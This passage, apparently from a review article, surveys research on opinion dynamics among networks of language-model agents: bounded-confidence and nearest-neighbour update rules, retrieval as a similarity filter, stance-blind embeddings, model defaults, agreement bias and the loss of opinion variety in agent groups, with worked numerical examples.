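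For opinions on a single line, Ceragioli and colleagues proved that everyone reaches agreement if n is at most 2k + 1. If the 30 agents are numbered from lowest to highest opinion and k is 15, the lowest agent hears agents 2 to 16 and the highest hears agents 15 to 29. Both hear agents 15 and 16, which draws the lowest and highest opinions toward each other, so the range of opinions shrinks toward zero. If k is 14, the lowest agent hears agents 2 to 15 and the highest hears agents 16 to 29. The two lists no longer overlap, and the population can split.

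Populations may form fewer groups than the limit allows. When Rossi and Frasca simulated 20 agents with k at 5, they typically got two groups of ten, although the limit allows four.

Some agents may also end up outside any closed group. Suppose there are 14 agents and each hears the four others closest to it in opinion (k = 4). Five sit at 0, two at 0.4, two at 0.6 and five at 1. An agent at 0.4 hears its companion at 0.4, the two at 0.6 and one of the five at 0. These four opinions average 0.4, so it stays where it is, and the agents at 0.6 do likewise. The agents at 0 and 1 hear only their own groups, so they do not move either. The four agents in the middle therefore stay there permanently without drawing the two camps together.

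Influence under the HK rule with equal bounds is always mutual, which makes that model much easier to analyse. *Generalized solutions to opinion dynamics models with discontinuities* (Ceragioli, Frasca and colleagues, 2021) shows that the average opinion of a nearest-neighbour population can change and that, if k is above 1, the population need not settle into separate clusters.

### Newcomers, leaders and departures

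Under the nearest-neighbour rule, only the order of the distances matters. If k is 5 and two groups of ten sit at 0.50 and 0.51, each agent has nine others in its group at distance zero, so it never hears the other group. The groups stay apart permanently, whereas any confidence bound above 0.01 would merge them. But no agent becomes isolated for holding an unusual view. If one agent is at 1 and everyone else is at 0, it still hears five others and moves to join them.

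Under the k-nearest-neighbor rule, a newcomer cannot disturb a closed group whose members agree exactly. Rossi and Frasca started with ten agents at opinion 0.4 and added four more at random positions. With k = 5, all four newcomers moved to 0.4 and the original ten stayed there. With a confidence bound of 0.25 instead, three newcomers joined the group and shifted its opinion, while the fourth remained alone.

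Leaders, agents whose opinions stay fixed, have the same difficulty. Under the HK rule, a leader within the bound gradually draws a whole cluster toward itself. Under the nearest-neighbor rule with k at 5, a cluster of 50 agents would never hear the leader, because each agent has 49 others at distance zero. Rossi and Frasca conclude that leaders are unsuited to steering a population under this rule.

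This protection is weaker for agents that write text, because members of a group rarely write exactly the same thing. A member will hear an outsider whose text is closer to its own than the text of its fifth-closest groupmate. Leaders can also influence agents before the groups have closed.

A group that withstands newcomers can still break up when a member leaves. Suppose 30 agents form five groups of six, with k = 5, and one agent leaves the group whose opinion is 0.2. Each of the remaining five now has only four fellow members, so it also hears one agent from the nearest other group, say at 0.4. All five then drift to 0.4 and join that group. Ceragioli and colleagues proved that clusters withstand the loss of any one member only if they all have more than k + 1 members. On a platform that keeps deleting agents, groups close to the minimum size would therefore not last.

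Large clusters can split permanently after small changes in their members' opinions. With k at 5, a cluster of up to 11 agents comes back together, but a cluster of 12 or more can stay split because it contains enough agents for two closed groups. Small random shifts merge clusters under the HK rule, but under similarity search they can break up a population of 30 that already agrees. The new groups would at first differ only by about the size of the shifts.

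### An early test with language models

In *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*, McGuinness, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a nearest-neighbour rule on 30 copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each agent privately stored a fixed number of sentences about flowers. In every round, they asked each agent to "Describe the prettiest flower in a single sentence" and embedded each answer as a list of 768 numbers. For each agent, they found the k others with the closest answers and chose one of these at random as its partner.

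The partner's answer usually went into the agent's store and could influence what the agent wrote later. With probability p, the partner instead repeated the agent's own answer, which McGuinness and colleagues call mirroring. They called each group of agents that named the same flower a silo, and ran eight random starts of 80 rounds for each combination of settings.

At small k, the agents settled into several silos with unchanging members. With k around 15 and little mirroring, they typically ended in one silo. At larger k, several silos often remained after 80 rounds, but agents kept switching between them or one silo was slowly absorbing the rest. More mirroring slowed the process, and when p was 1 the number of silos never changed because no information passed between agents.

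The first two results fit the group-size limit well. A group is closed when every member's k possible partners all belong to it, so nothing from outside can enter the members' stores. Such a group still needs at least k + 1 members, even though the agents drew one partner at random instead of averaging k opinions. The limit does not apply exactly to silos, because two closed groups can prefer the same flower, and a group too small to stay closed may not have broken up by round 80.

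The third result seems to conflict with the derivation, which allows only one closed group when k is 15 or more. McGuinness and colleagues compare the extra silos to polarization among people who receive too much information. A simpler explanation is that the runs were too short. The team extended one run with k = 29 and p = 0.2, and its silos merged into one after about 105 rounds.

Counting contacts suggests why agreement can take longer at k = 29 than at k = 15. Suppose 20 agents prefer roses, ten prefer lilies, and answers that name the same flower are always closest:

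| | k = 15 | k = 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lily agent's partner prefers roses | 6 in 15 | 20 in 29 |
| Chance that a rose agent's partner prefers lilies | 0 | 10 in 29 |
| Expected contacts per round, lily agents hearing roses | 4 | 6.9 |
| Expected contacts per round, rose agents hearing lilies | 0 | 6.9 |

When k is 15, members of the larger group hear only each other, while members of the smaller group still hear the larger one. When k is 29, the number of contacts is the same in both directions, so contacts alone favor neither flower. A moderate filter can therefore speed up agreement by protecting the majority, even though a narrow filter prevents agreement.

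The experiment shows that choosing partners by similarity can keep copies of one language model divided, at least for 80 rounds. It is weaker evidence about values, because the agents had no reasons for preferring one flower to another and nothing at stake.

### A mathematical stand-in for the flower experiment

Language models are too complicated for proofs of this kind, so Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues (2025) replaced each one with a simple random generator in *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models*. In the version they analysed, a "text" is a number that an agent draws from one of two bell curves, which stand for two topics or preferences. The curves are centred at −1 and 1 and have the same standard deviation σ. The agent uses the curve at −1 with probability w and the other with probability 1 − w.

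Each agent also stores r numbers. When it receives a new number, it discards the stored number furthest from the new one and recalculates w:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{h=1}^{r}\frac{w}{w+(1-w)\,e^{2x_h/\sigma^2}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_r$ are the numbers in the store. If σ is small, each term is close to 1 for a number near −1 and close to 0 for a number near 1, so the new w is roughly the share of the store that lies near −1. For example, an agent with two numbers near −1 and three near 1 has a w of about 0.4. If it receives another number near 1, this replaces one of the two near −1, and w falls to about 0.2. One more such number brings w almost to zero, and the agent then rarely produces numbers near −1.

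Discarding the most distant entry strengthens majorities. Suppose an agent stores five entries, and two thirds of the numbers that reach it lie near 1. Its store gains an entry near 1 twice as often as it loses one, until it is full of them. In the long run, most of its entries lie near 1 about 89 per cent of the time. If the agent discarded its oldest entry instead, this would be true 79 per cent of the time. What an agent forgets can therefore affect how quickly a minority view disappears.

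Wang and colleagues proved two results about polarization. They call a population polarized if every agent strongly favours one of the two curves and stores only numbers near that curve's centre. This definition is unusual because it includes populations in full agreement, where all the agents favour the same curve.

The first theorem applies when any agent can hear any other. From every starting state, the population has at least a fixed positive chance of being polarized after (5r + 2)m updates, where m is the number of agents. Because this chance recurs, polarization in the paper's sense eventually occurs with probability one. The theorem therefore shows that agents become one-sided, but not that they divide into camps. It also gives little indication of how long this takes. For 30 agents with five entries each, the guaranteed chance for one step of the proof alone is less than one in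 10²³⁸ per attempt.

The second theorem is about camps. It assumes that agents hear only their k nearest neighbours and that the population already consists of two opposed camps with more than k members each, the same minimum size as in the derivation above. It then gives a lower bound on the probability that the population is still polarized after a certain number of updates. For 30 agents the bounds are:

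| Standard deviation σ | After about 200 updates | After about 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 0.0003% |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 800 million | practically zero |

The bounds fall so steeply because the proof counts only runs in which every number lands within 0.5 of its centre. With σ at 0.2, a number falls outside this range about 1.2 per cent of the time, and the chance that none does in about 200 updates is roughly 8 per cent. But a number 0.6 from its own centre is still much closer to that centre than to the other one, so the low bounds do not mean that the camps would probably dissolve. The flower experiment does not provide a value for σ, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how long its silos would have lasted.

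The camps in this model need not be permanent. Bell curves have no outer limit, so a long enough run of extreme numbers can turn any agent to the other side, even if its camp hears nobody else. Closed groups in the averaging models cannot break up this way, because their members always repeat the same opinion.

In simulations with 30 possible preferences, the number of silos fell as k rose, as it had among the language models up to about k = 15. With k at 29 and p at 0.2, all 50 runs had a single silo by step 200, which supports the view that the extra silos in the flower experiment were temporary. But the simulated agents changed silos more slowly than the language models did, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that language models behave enough like these generators for the theorems to apply to them.

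### Similar texts with opposite views

The main objection to treating retrieval as a confidence bound is that embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. A text in favour of a policy and a text against it can use nearly the same words and end up close together. This hardly mattered in the flower experiment, because an agent that prefers roses writes about roses and one that prefers lilies writes about lilies. On most value questions, however, opposing sides discuss the same topic.

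Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, tested how well a widely used embedding model separates the two sides of a debate. They compared the similarity scores of agreeing and opposing pairs of statements from Kialo, a debating website. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of scores, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.004. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an agreeing pair would score higher than an opposing pair only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers trained the model to separate the two sides, the divergence rose to 0.44, which corresponds to more than 70 per cent on the same assumption.

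They then searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for texts similar to "Abortion is healthcare" and "Abortion is murder". They used party as a rough guide to stance:

| Query and similarity cutoff | Before stance training | After stance training |
|---|---|---|
| "Abortion is healthcare", 0.70 | 98 of 129 from Democrats (76%) | 43 of 47 from Democrats (91%) |
| "Abortion is murder", 0.60 | 95 of 141 from Republicans (67%) | 12 of 15 from Republicans (80%) |

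Even before the training, the search favoured the side that agreed with the query. One likely reason is that the parties describe abortion in different words, so matching the wording partly matches the stance. Democrats wrote about 61 per cent of all the tweets and Republicans about 37 per cent, although the shares among tweets on abortion may differ.

Before the training, four of the five tweets most similar to "Abortion is healthcare" came from Republicans who rejected the claim, some by repeating it with a "not" added. With the same embedding model, an agent that fetched only the top five tweets would have read mostly opponents' tweets, while one that fetched every tweet above the cutoff would have read mostly allies' tweets.

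More recent models have the same weakness. Sparacino and colleagues used embedding models to find arguments that support or attack a given claim, and stated the desired side in the query. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tried, 39.7 per cent of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If both sides were equally common, about half the results of a search that ignored stance would take the wrong side. Adding a second model that processes the query together with each candidate argument reduced the error only to 38.5 per cent.

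Training on arguments from the wrong side cut the stance error to 2 per cent. But on another test set, it raised the share of results that took the right side on the wrong topic, from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. A broader mix of training examples reduced this side effect in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but in the two weaker models it brought back many of the stance errors.

If agents all search a shared store for texts on the same disputed question, ordinary retrieval sorts them poorly by values. It may even show them their opponents' texts, since a sharp reply often repeats the words it attacks. Agents who average what they read would then tend toward agreement.

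Sorting by values becomes more likely if the two sides use different vocabularies, if the system uses embeddings trained to recognize stance, or if it matches agents by their answers to a value questionnaire. Even if the search doesn't sort by values, an agent whose store contains only texts from its own side will retrieve only those texts. Differences in topic can also separate agents. Agents that work on medicine and agents that work on finance may rarely fetch each other's texts, and this lack of contact, rather than any earlier disagreement, could lead the two groups to develop different values.

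### Agents that reread their own work

Retrieval can influence opinions only if agents use what they fetch. Xiong and colleagues found that they often do. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following, and it appeared in all three agents they tested. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. However, some stored cases had little effect even on very similar tasks.

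The same habit spreads mistakes. An agent copies a stored error, the software stores the copy, and a later search may return both. Xiong and colleagues compared success rates under different rules for what to store:

| What the software stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
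| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results checked against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents clearly worse than storing nothing new. Checking results against the correct answer helped all three, but value questions have no such answer. A language model could approve or reject stored opinions instead, but it would probably favour some views over others, and its preferences would shape the memory of every agent that relies on it.

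When an agent has a private store, retrieval mostly returns the agent's own earlier writing, which has much the same effect as mirroring in the flower experiment. If 80 per cent of what an agent reads is its own latest view, other agents can influence it only a fifth as often. The agents can still reach agreement, but it takes about five times as long.

Old entries can have a more lasting effect. If searches keep returning an agent's first answers, those answers act like the initial opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which never lose their influence. Suppose two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives half its weight to its first answer and half to the average of their current opinions. They settle at 0.35 and 0.65, so a memory can preserve disagreement even when the agents hear each other in every round.

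This anchor holds only while the stored text stays the same. Many newer systems let agents summarize or rewrite their memories, and Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summaries can gradually distort the content. An agent could then drift from its first answers even if it never read anyone else's.

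## Experiments on how language models respond to distant opinions

Similarity search limits which views reach an agent. The language model running the agent might also discount distant views that do reach it, in which case the agent would have a confidence bound even if it read everything.

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which agents played people with different views. According to *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), the agents tended to converge on the truth about the subject, but prompting them to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs, could break the agreement. The experiment suggested that agents split only if they are instructed to resist other views. Language models can therefore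 act out something like a confidence bound on request, but finding out whether they have a weaker one without such prompting takes more careful measurement.

### From conversations to update rules

In most of these experiments, researchers assign each agent a stance through its prompt, let the agents write and read for several rounds, turn each agent's position into a number after every round, and look for the update rule that best predicts the next round's numbers.

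Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, measure each agent's opinion with a questionnaire. After each round, every agent rates six statements about subsidies for electric cars from 1 to 7. Three of the statements favour subsidies and three oppose them. The composite score runs from −1 to 1. If the statements are weighted equally, an agent that gives 6 to the favourable statements and 3 to the others scores 0.5. An agent that gives 6 to all of them scores 0, so a tendency to agree with any statement does not count as support.

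Suppose an agent at 0.6 reads two peers, at 0.4 and −0.8. Averaging with equal weights predicts a move to 0.07. The HK rule with a bound of 0.5 leaves out the distant peer and predicts 0.5. If the agent's next score is 0.48, the HK rule has the smaller error. To compare rules, researchers add up these errors over all agents and rounds, and penalize rules with more adjustable settings. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for this. If two rules were equally plausible beforehand, a BIC lead of 3 points means odds of about 4.5 to 1 for the better one, and a lead of 10 means about 150 to 1.

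### Six models discuss subsidies

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran groups of ten agents for 20 rounds, five times for each of six language models. All agents in a group used the same model. Each had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and the starting opinions were evenly spaced from −0.8 to 0.8. In the main condition, every agent read every statement from the previous round, along with its own recent opinions. A control group had the same personas and questionnaire but no discussion.

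The candidate rules were no change, DeGroot averaging, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, bounded confidence, a drift of all agents toward one common point, and a pull toward two opposite poles. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ten opinions, which started at 0.47:

| Model | Final spread, no discussion | Final spread, everyone hears everyone | Best-fitting rule | BIC lead over the next rule |
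|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen (5 of 5 runs) | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Pull toward two poles (5 of 5) | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | Drift to a common point (4 of 5) | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen (5 of 5) | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen (5 of 5) | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Undecided | 0.7 |

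Bounded confidence was not the best rule for any of the six. The leading rules for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too close to separate, but on a second issue, the four-day working week, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fit best in all five of the model's runs. The fitting procedure recovered the correct rule from artificial data, so it would probably have detected a narrow bound. It could not have detected a bound of 1.6 or more, because no two agents started more than 1.6 apart, and a bound that excludes nobody gives the same results as averaging.

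The choice among the other rules is less certain. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues doubled the number of agents and rounds, the best rule changed for some models. GPT-4.1 followed the common drift in three runs and the Friedkin–Johnsen rule in two. The groups' behavior was more stable. GPT-4.1 agents stayed more divided than the others, and most other groups came close to agreement.

The spread of Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 0.47 to 0.16 in discussion, but it fell just as much in the control, where they read nothing from other agents, so the fall is not evidence of strong mutual influence. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart in the control, so discussion brought them much closer together than a comparison with their starting positions suggests.

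A further test used five personas strongly in favour of subsidies and five strongly against. Without discussion, every agent of the five models in this test stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, some of them did not:

| Model | Final spread, no discussion | Final spread, discussion | Agents still on their own side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
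| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Half of the Claude Opus 5 agents moved by more than 0.5, which shows that these agents did not ignore the other camp. Among GPT-4.1 and Gemini agents, the two camps survived, as they would under a confidence bound. But these agents also held their positions when no agents with distant opinions were present, so sticking to their personas is enough to explain why the camps survived.

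### When agents choose whom to hear

In another condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let each agent name the peers it took seriously, based only on what those peers had written, and then showed it only their statements. Their index of preference for like-minded peers is the average distance to the peers an agent dropped minus the average distance to those it kept. An agent that drops peers 0.90 away on average and keeps peers 0.41 away has an index of +0.49.

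| Model | Preference for similar peers | Final spread, chosen peers | Final spread, everyone hears everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.33 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.17 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1 agents picked peers who shared their views and remained in two separate groups, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents had no such preference and converged. The GPT-4.1 result is the best evidence so far that a language model can produce something like a confidence bound without a programmed filter, although the bound affects what the agents choose to read rather than how they respond to it.

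The indices near zero are harder to interpret because a group that agrees early has no distant peers left to drop, so its index will be small whatever its members prefer. When GPT-4.1 agents all started from a neutral opinion, their preference for similar peers also vanished. A preference for similar peers does not always keep a group divided, since Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended slightly closer together when they chose their peers.

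Letting agents choose their peers preserved existing divisions. It never created new ones from a neutral start, where every population ended with a spread of about 0.03. No population polarized, even when agents could keep only the most compelling peer or were strongly instructed to favour arguments for their own side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also labelled agents as members of opposing groups, and the spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58. They call this polarization, but the same personas reached 0.60 without any discussion. The labels may only have stopped the discussion from bringing agents together.

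### The pull of the model default

A model default is the stance a language model drifts toward on a topic whatever stance its prompt assigns. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compared its influence with that of other agents. Thirty agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control on randomly generated networks. Before each post, an agent read up to ten earlier posts, drawn at random from the agents it was linked to. The researchers scored each post by comparing it with a text for and a text against the topic statement, using the stance-trained embedding model of Ghafouri and colleagues. The fullest rule they fitted was

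$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_s x_i(t)+\lambda_p\,\bar{x}_i(t)+\lambda_0 x_i(0)+\lambda_d\,d$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average opinion of agent i's peers and d is the model default. The four weights on the agent's current opinion, its peers' opinions, its first opinion and the default add up to 1. In the version that gives similar peers more weight, each peer's weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma|x_i-x_j|}$, so a larger γ makes the weight fall faster with distance.

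| Model and topic | Default d | Weight on default | Weight on peers | Weight on first opinion | Discount γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
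| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 75 |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 2.7 |

The default outweighs peers in every row, though only barely for Gemma 3 on gun control. For example, two Llama 3.1 agents discussing climate change might start at −1 and 1 and read the same mix of posts, in a population with an average opinion of 0. With the weights in the table, they would settle at about 0.58 and 0.69, almost entirely because of the default.

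Adding a default to the fitted rule cut the error in predicting a population's average opinion by up to 88 per cent, with the largest gains for Llama 3.1. The only case where it did not help was Gemma 3 on climate. The error in predicting the variance of opinions hardly changed. The default therefore explains a group's average opinion much better than it explains how divided the group remains, which is what a confidence bound would mainly affect.

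Giving extra weight to similar peers changed the error by a few per cent at most, and not measurably once the rule included a default. Probine and colleagues call this weight "weakly identified" under their design, which means that very different values fit the data about equally well. The fitted values of γ range from zero, which is no discount for distance, to 75, where the search stopped. At 75, a peer only 0.1 away counts less than a thousandth as much as one with the same opinion.

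An example shows why γ is hard to estimate from the data. Suppose a Qwen3 agent at 0.5 reads one peer at 0.5 and another at −0.5 about climate change. The peers' plain average is 0, and with γ at 1.2 it shifts to about 0.27. But peers have a weight of only 0.10, so the two predictions for the agent's next opinion differ by less than 0.03. The one-step errors that Probine and colleagues report are typically between 0.12 and 0.15. Random contact makes γ even harder to estimate, because every agent reads a similar mix of posts, whose average is hard to distinguish from a constant pull. A better design would show otherwise similar agents either near or distant opinions and compare their responses.

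The default may be partly an artefact of measurement. An agent's score comes from the prompt that assigns its opinion until it posts, and from its posts afterwards. If posts systematically score higher than prompts with the same meaning, the fitting will treat the jump as drift toward a default. Probine and colleagues warn that the term may combine the model's own leanings with effects of prompting and scoring. However, they reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post, which should have made it harder to drift.

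### Agreeing with the statement

Two agents can also end up on the same side because both tend to say yes. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated this habit from the default by asking about each topic twice, once with the statement negated. They ran five-round dialogues between pairs of agents on 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi, with opinions from −2 to 2. They modelled each agent's expected shift as

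$$\Delta x_i=\alpha(x_j-x_i)+\beta_T(\pm d-x_i)+\beta_A(2-x_i)+\beta_F(x_1(0)-x_i)$$

The first term is the partner's influence, the second is the default, the third is a tendency to agree, and the fourth is an anchoring effect, which pulls the second speaker toward the first speaker's opening position. Each effect fades over the rounds. Negating the statement reverses the sign of the default d but leaves the tendency to agree unchanged.

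Suppose both agents are at 0, the default is 1, $\beta_T$ is 0.3, $\beta_A$ is 0.1, and there is no anchoring. The agent moves by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 on the original statement and by −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 on the negated one. The effect of the default is half the difference between these shifts, 0.3, and the effect of the tendency to agree is half their sum, 0.2. A researcher who used only the original statement could not separate the two effects.

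The default alone explained more of the movement than any other single term in all six models. The partner's influence came second in most models. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, which moved least overall, this influence tended to be at least as strong as the default. The tendency to agree was strong in Llama 3.1, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and reversed in Qwen2.5. Anchoring predicted very little. Brockers and colleagues assumed that the partner's influence grows in proportion to the distance between opinions, and they left testing a confidence threshold to future work.

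A tendency to agree can lead a population to endorse contradictory claims. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship stays the same after all its parts have been replaced. In each meeting, one agent argued for its view, and the other could move one point toward it on a seven-point scale. Populations came to agree with the statement they were given, whether it said the ship was the same or not the same.

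The two models in this experiment reached this result differently. Llama 3 agents accepted almost any opinion, and those who agreed with the statement accepted even strong disagreement every time. Mistral agents readily accepted opinions in favour of the statement and mostly resisted those against it. This selectivity is not a confidence bound, under which an agent that strongly disagrees should be most open to others who disagree. Mistral agents resisted such opinions whatever their own position, so nearly all of them moved in one direction. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that the agents show "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement".

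### Evidence that depends on the instructions

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents carry out the dynamics that their prompts describe. Probine and colleagues report that the study found the HK rule describes single steps of the agents' interactions well. This result seems to support bounded confidence, but given what was tested, it shows that the agents follow instructions, much like the prompted confirmation bias in the other 2024 experiment. The results also changed with the wording of the prompts and even with blank spaces in them.

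A similar doubt applies to some of the evidence for averaging. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents about an invented person named Noah to avoid default opinions. Five DeepSeek V3 agents with different starting opinions followed the DeGroot rule almost exactly. But the prompt in every round told the agents to "Combine others' messages with your previous opinions", which is close to an instruction to average. He and colleagues did not fit a bounded-confidence rule.

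Cisneros-Velarde tested distant opinions more directly, with 18 agents that had to decide how much funding "Thing A" should get. In one condition, half the agents began in favour of full funding and half in favour of none. After 90 rounds, 82 per cent of Llama 3 agents supported partial funding, 3 per cent supported full funding, and 16 per cent gave it none or refused to name an amount. Agents that remembered their past opinions compromised less, with 62 per cent ending at partial funding. Mistral agents in the same condition nearly all ended up giving no funding or declining to name an amount. The Llama 3 results show that agents starting at opposite extremes could still influence each other. However, a budget is easy to split, and agents may compromise less on questions with no natural midpoint.

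These differences between prompts and models are a reason to be cautious about the whole field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that when five well-known experiments on groups of language models were rerun under stricter design rules, the original group effects often vanished or reversed.

### How groups lose their variety

If agents ignored distant opinions, a group with a wide range of views should keep much of that range. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested how much variety groups lose, because some safety proposals use several language models as independent checks on one another. They gave 25 agents opinions from −1 to 1, balanced around neutral, on abortion, climate policy, immigration or the general direction of a country's politics. The agents wrote for ten rounds, and all agents in a run used the same small open model. For comparison,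 the same agents continued from the same first statements but read only their own previous text.

The variance of opinions was 0.573 after the first round:

| Who reads whom | Peers per agent | Average variance after ten rounds | Runs in which every non-neutral agent ended on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 0 | 0.324 | – |
| Neighbours on a ring, with a few shortcuts | 6 | 0.165 | 12 of 36 |
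| Two loosely linked communities | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 20 of 36 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 21 of 36 |

In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the same agents alone. Agents that read only their own output also lost a good deal of variance, nearly all of it between the first and second rounds. This was probably because the first prompt, unlike later ones, told them to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. Without the comparison, a researcher would have attributed this loss to the discussion too.

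The groups became more extreme on average. Their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, whereas it fell to 0.60 among agents on their own. In all 21 runs that ended in complete agreement, every agent was at the same extreme. Averaging cannot explain this, because the assigned opinions had a mean of zero. The scoring model tended to rate texts as more extreme than a human reader did, but it scored both conditions, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

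Only 2 of the 108 runs ended with at least seven firmly committed agents on each side, even though 13 of the 25 agents had a one-sentence instruction saying that, like people, they give more weight to information that supports their beliefs. Confirmation bias reportedly broke up the agreement in the 2024 experiment, but this instruction did not prevent convergence here.

Fadel and colleagues also tried to protect variety through prompts and rules for accepting new opinions. The most successful method removed names, grouped arguments by side and asked each agent to respond twice, with the order of the sides reversed. The agent changed its opinion only if both responses moved the same way. The method also reminded agents of arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. It doubled the average variance after ten rounds from 0.113 to 0.226, still well below the 0.324 of agents working alone.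 The methods mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round.

Much larger experiments also found that agents' opinions tend to converge. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, and labelled each link between two agents as friendly or unfriendly. Friendly links drew opinions together more strongly than unfriendly ones pushed them apart, though some groups still polarized. On political statements, discussion often moved groups to the right. Because the labels told agents whom to trust, these results do not isolate how agents respond to the distance between opinions.

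### One shared default or several

A default can be added to the HK rule to see how it affects clusters. Suppose each agent gives a weight λ to its default and the rest to the average of the opinions within its bound:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\sum_{j\in H_i(t)}x_j(t)}{|H_i(t)|}+\lambda\,d_i$$

If all agents are pulled toward the same default, however weakly, separate clusters eventually merge. Take two clusters at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a bound of 0.24 and λ at 0.05. The clusters are too far apart to influence each other, but each moves 5 per cent of the way toward the default in every round, so the gap between them also shrinks by 5 per cent. After 18 rounds the gap falls below 0.24, and the clusters merge in the next round.

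This also shows why a good fit to single steps can mislead. If the default is at 0.5, each cluster moves by only 0.015 in the first round. The ordinary HK rule, which predicts no movement, would fit that round almost exactly but still predict the wrong outcome.

Different defaults can have the opposite effect, depending on where the agents start. Suppose half the agents have a default of 0.3 and half a default of 0.7, with the bound still at 0.24 and λ now at 0.1. If each half starts at its own default, the halves stay 0.4 apart permanently. If everyone starts at 0.5, the halves move to 0.48 and 0.52 and stay in contact.

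Strong defaults can keep groups apart even if agents have no confidence bound. Suppose half the agents have one default and half have another. If every agent reads everyone, and gives its peers and its default the weights fitted to Gemma 3 on climate change, the two halves settle about 79 per cent as far apart as their defaults. A questionnaire would show two groups with different values, although they would not be clusters in the strict sense because each still influences the other.

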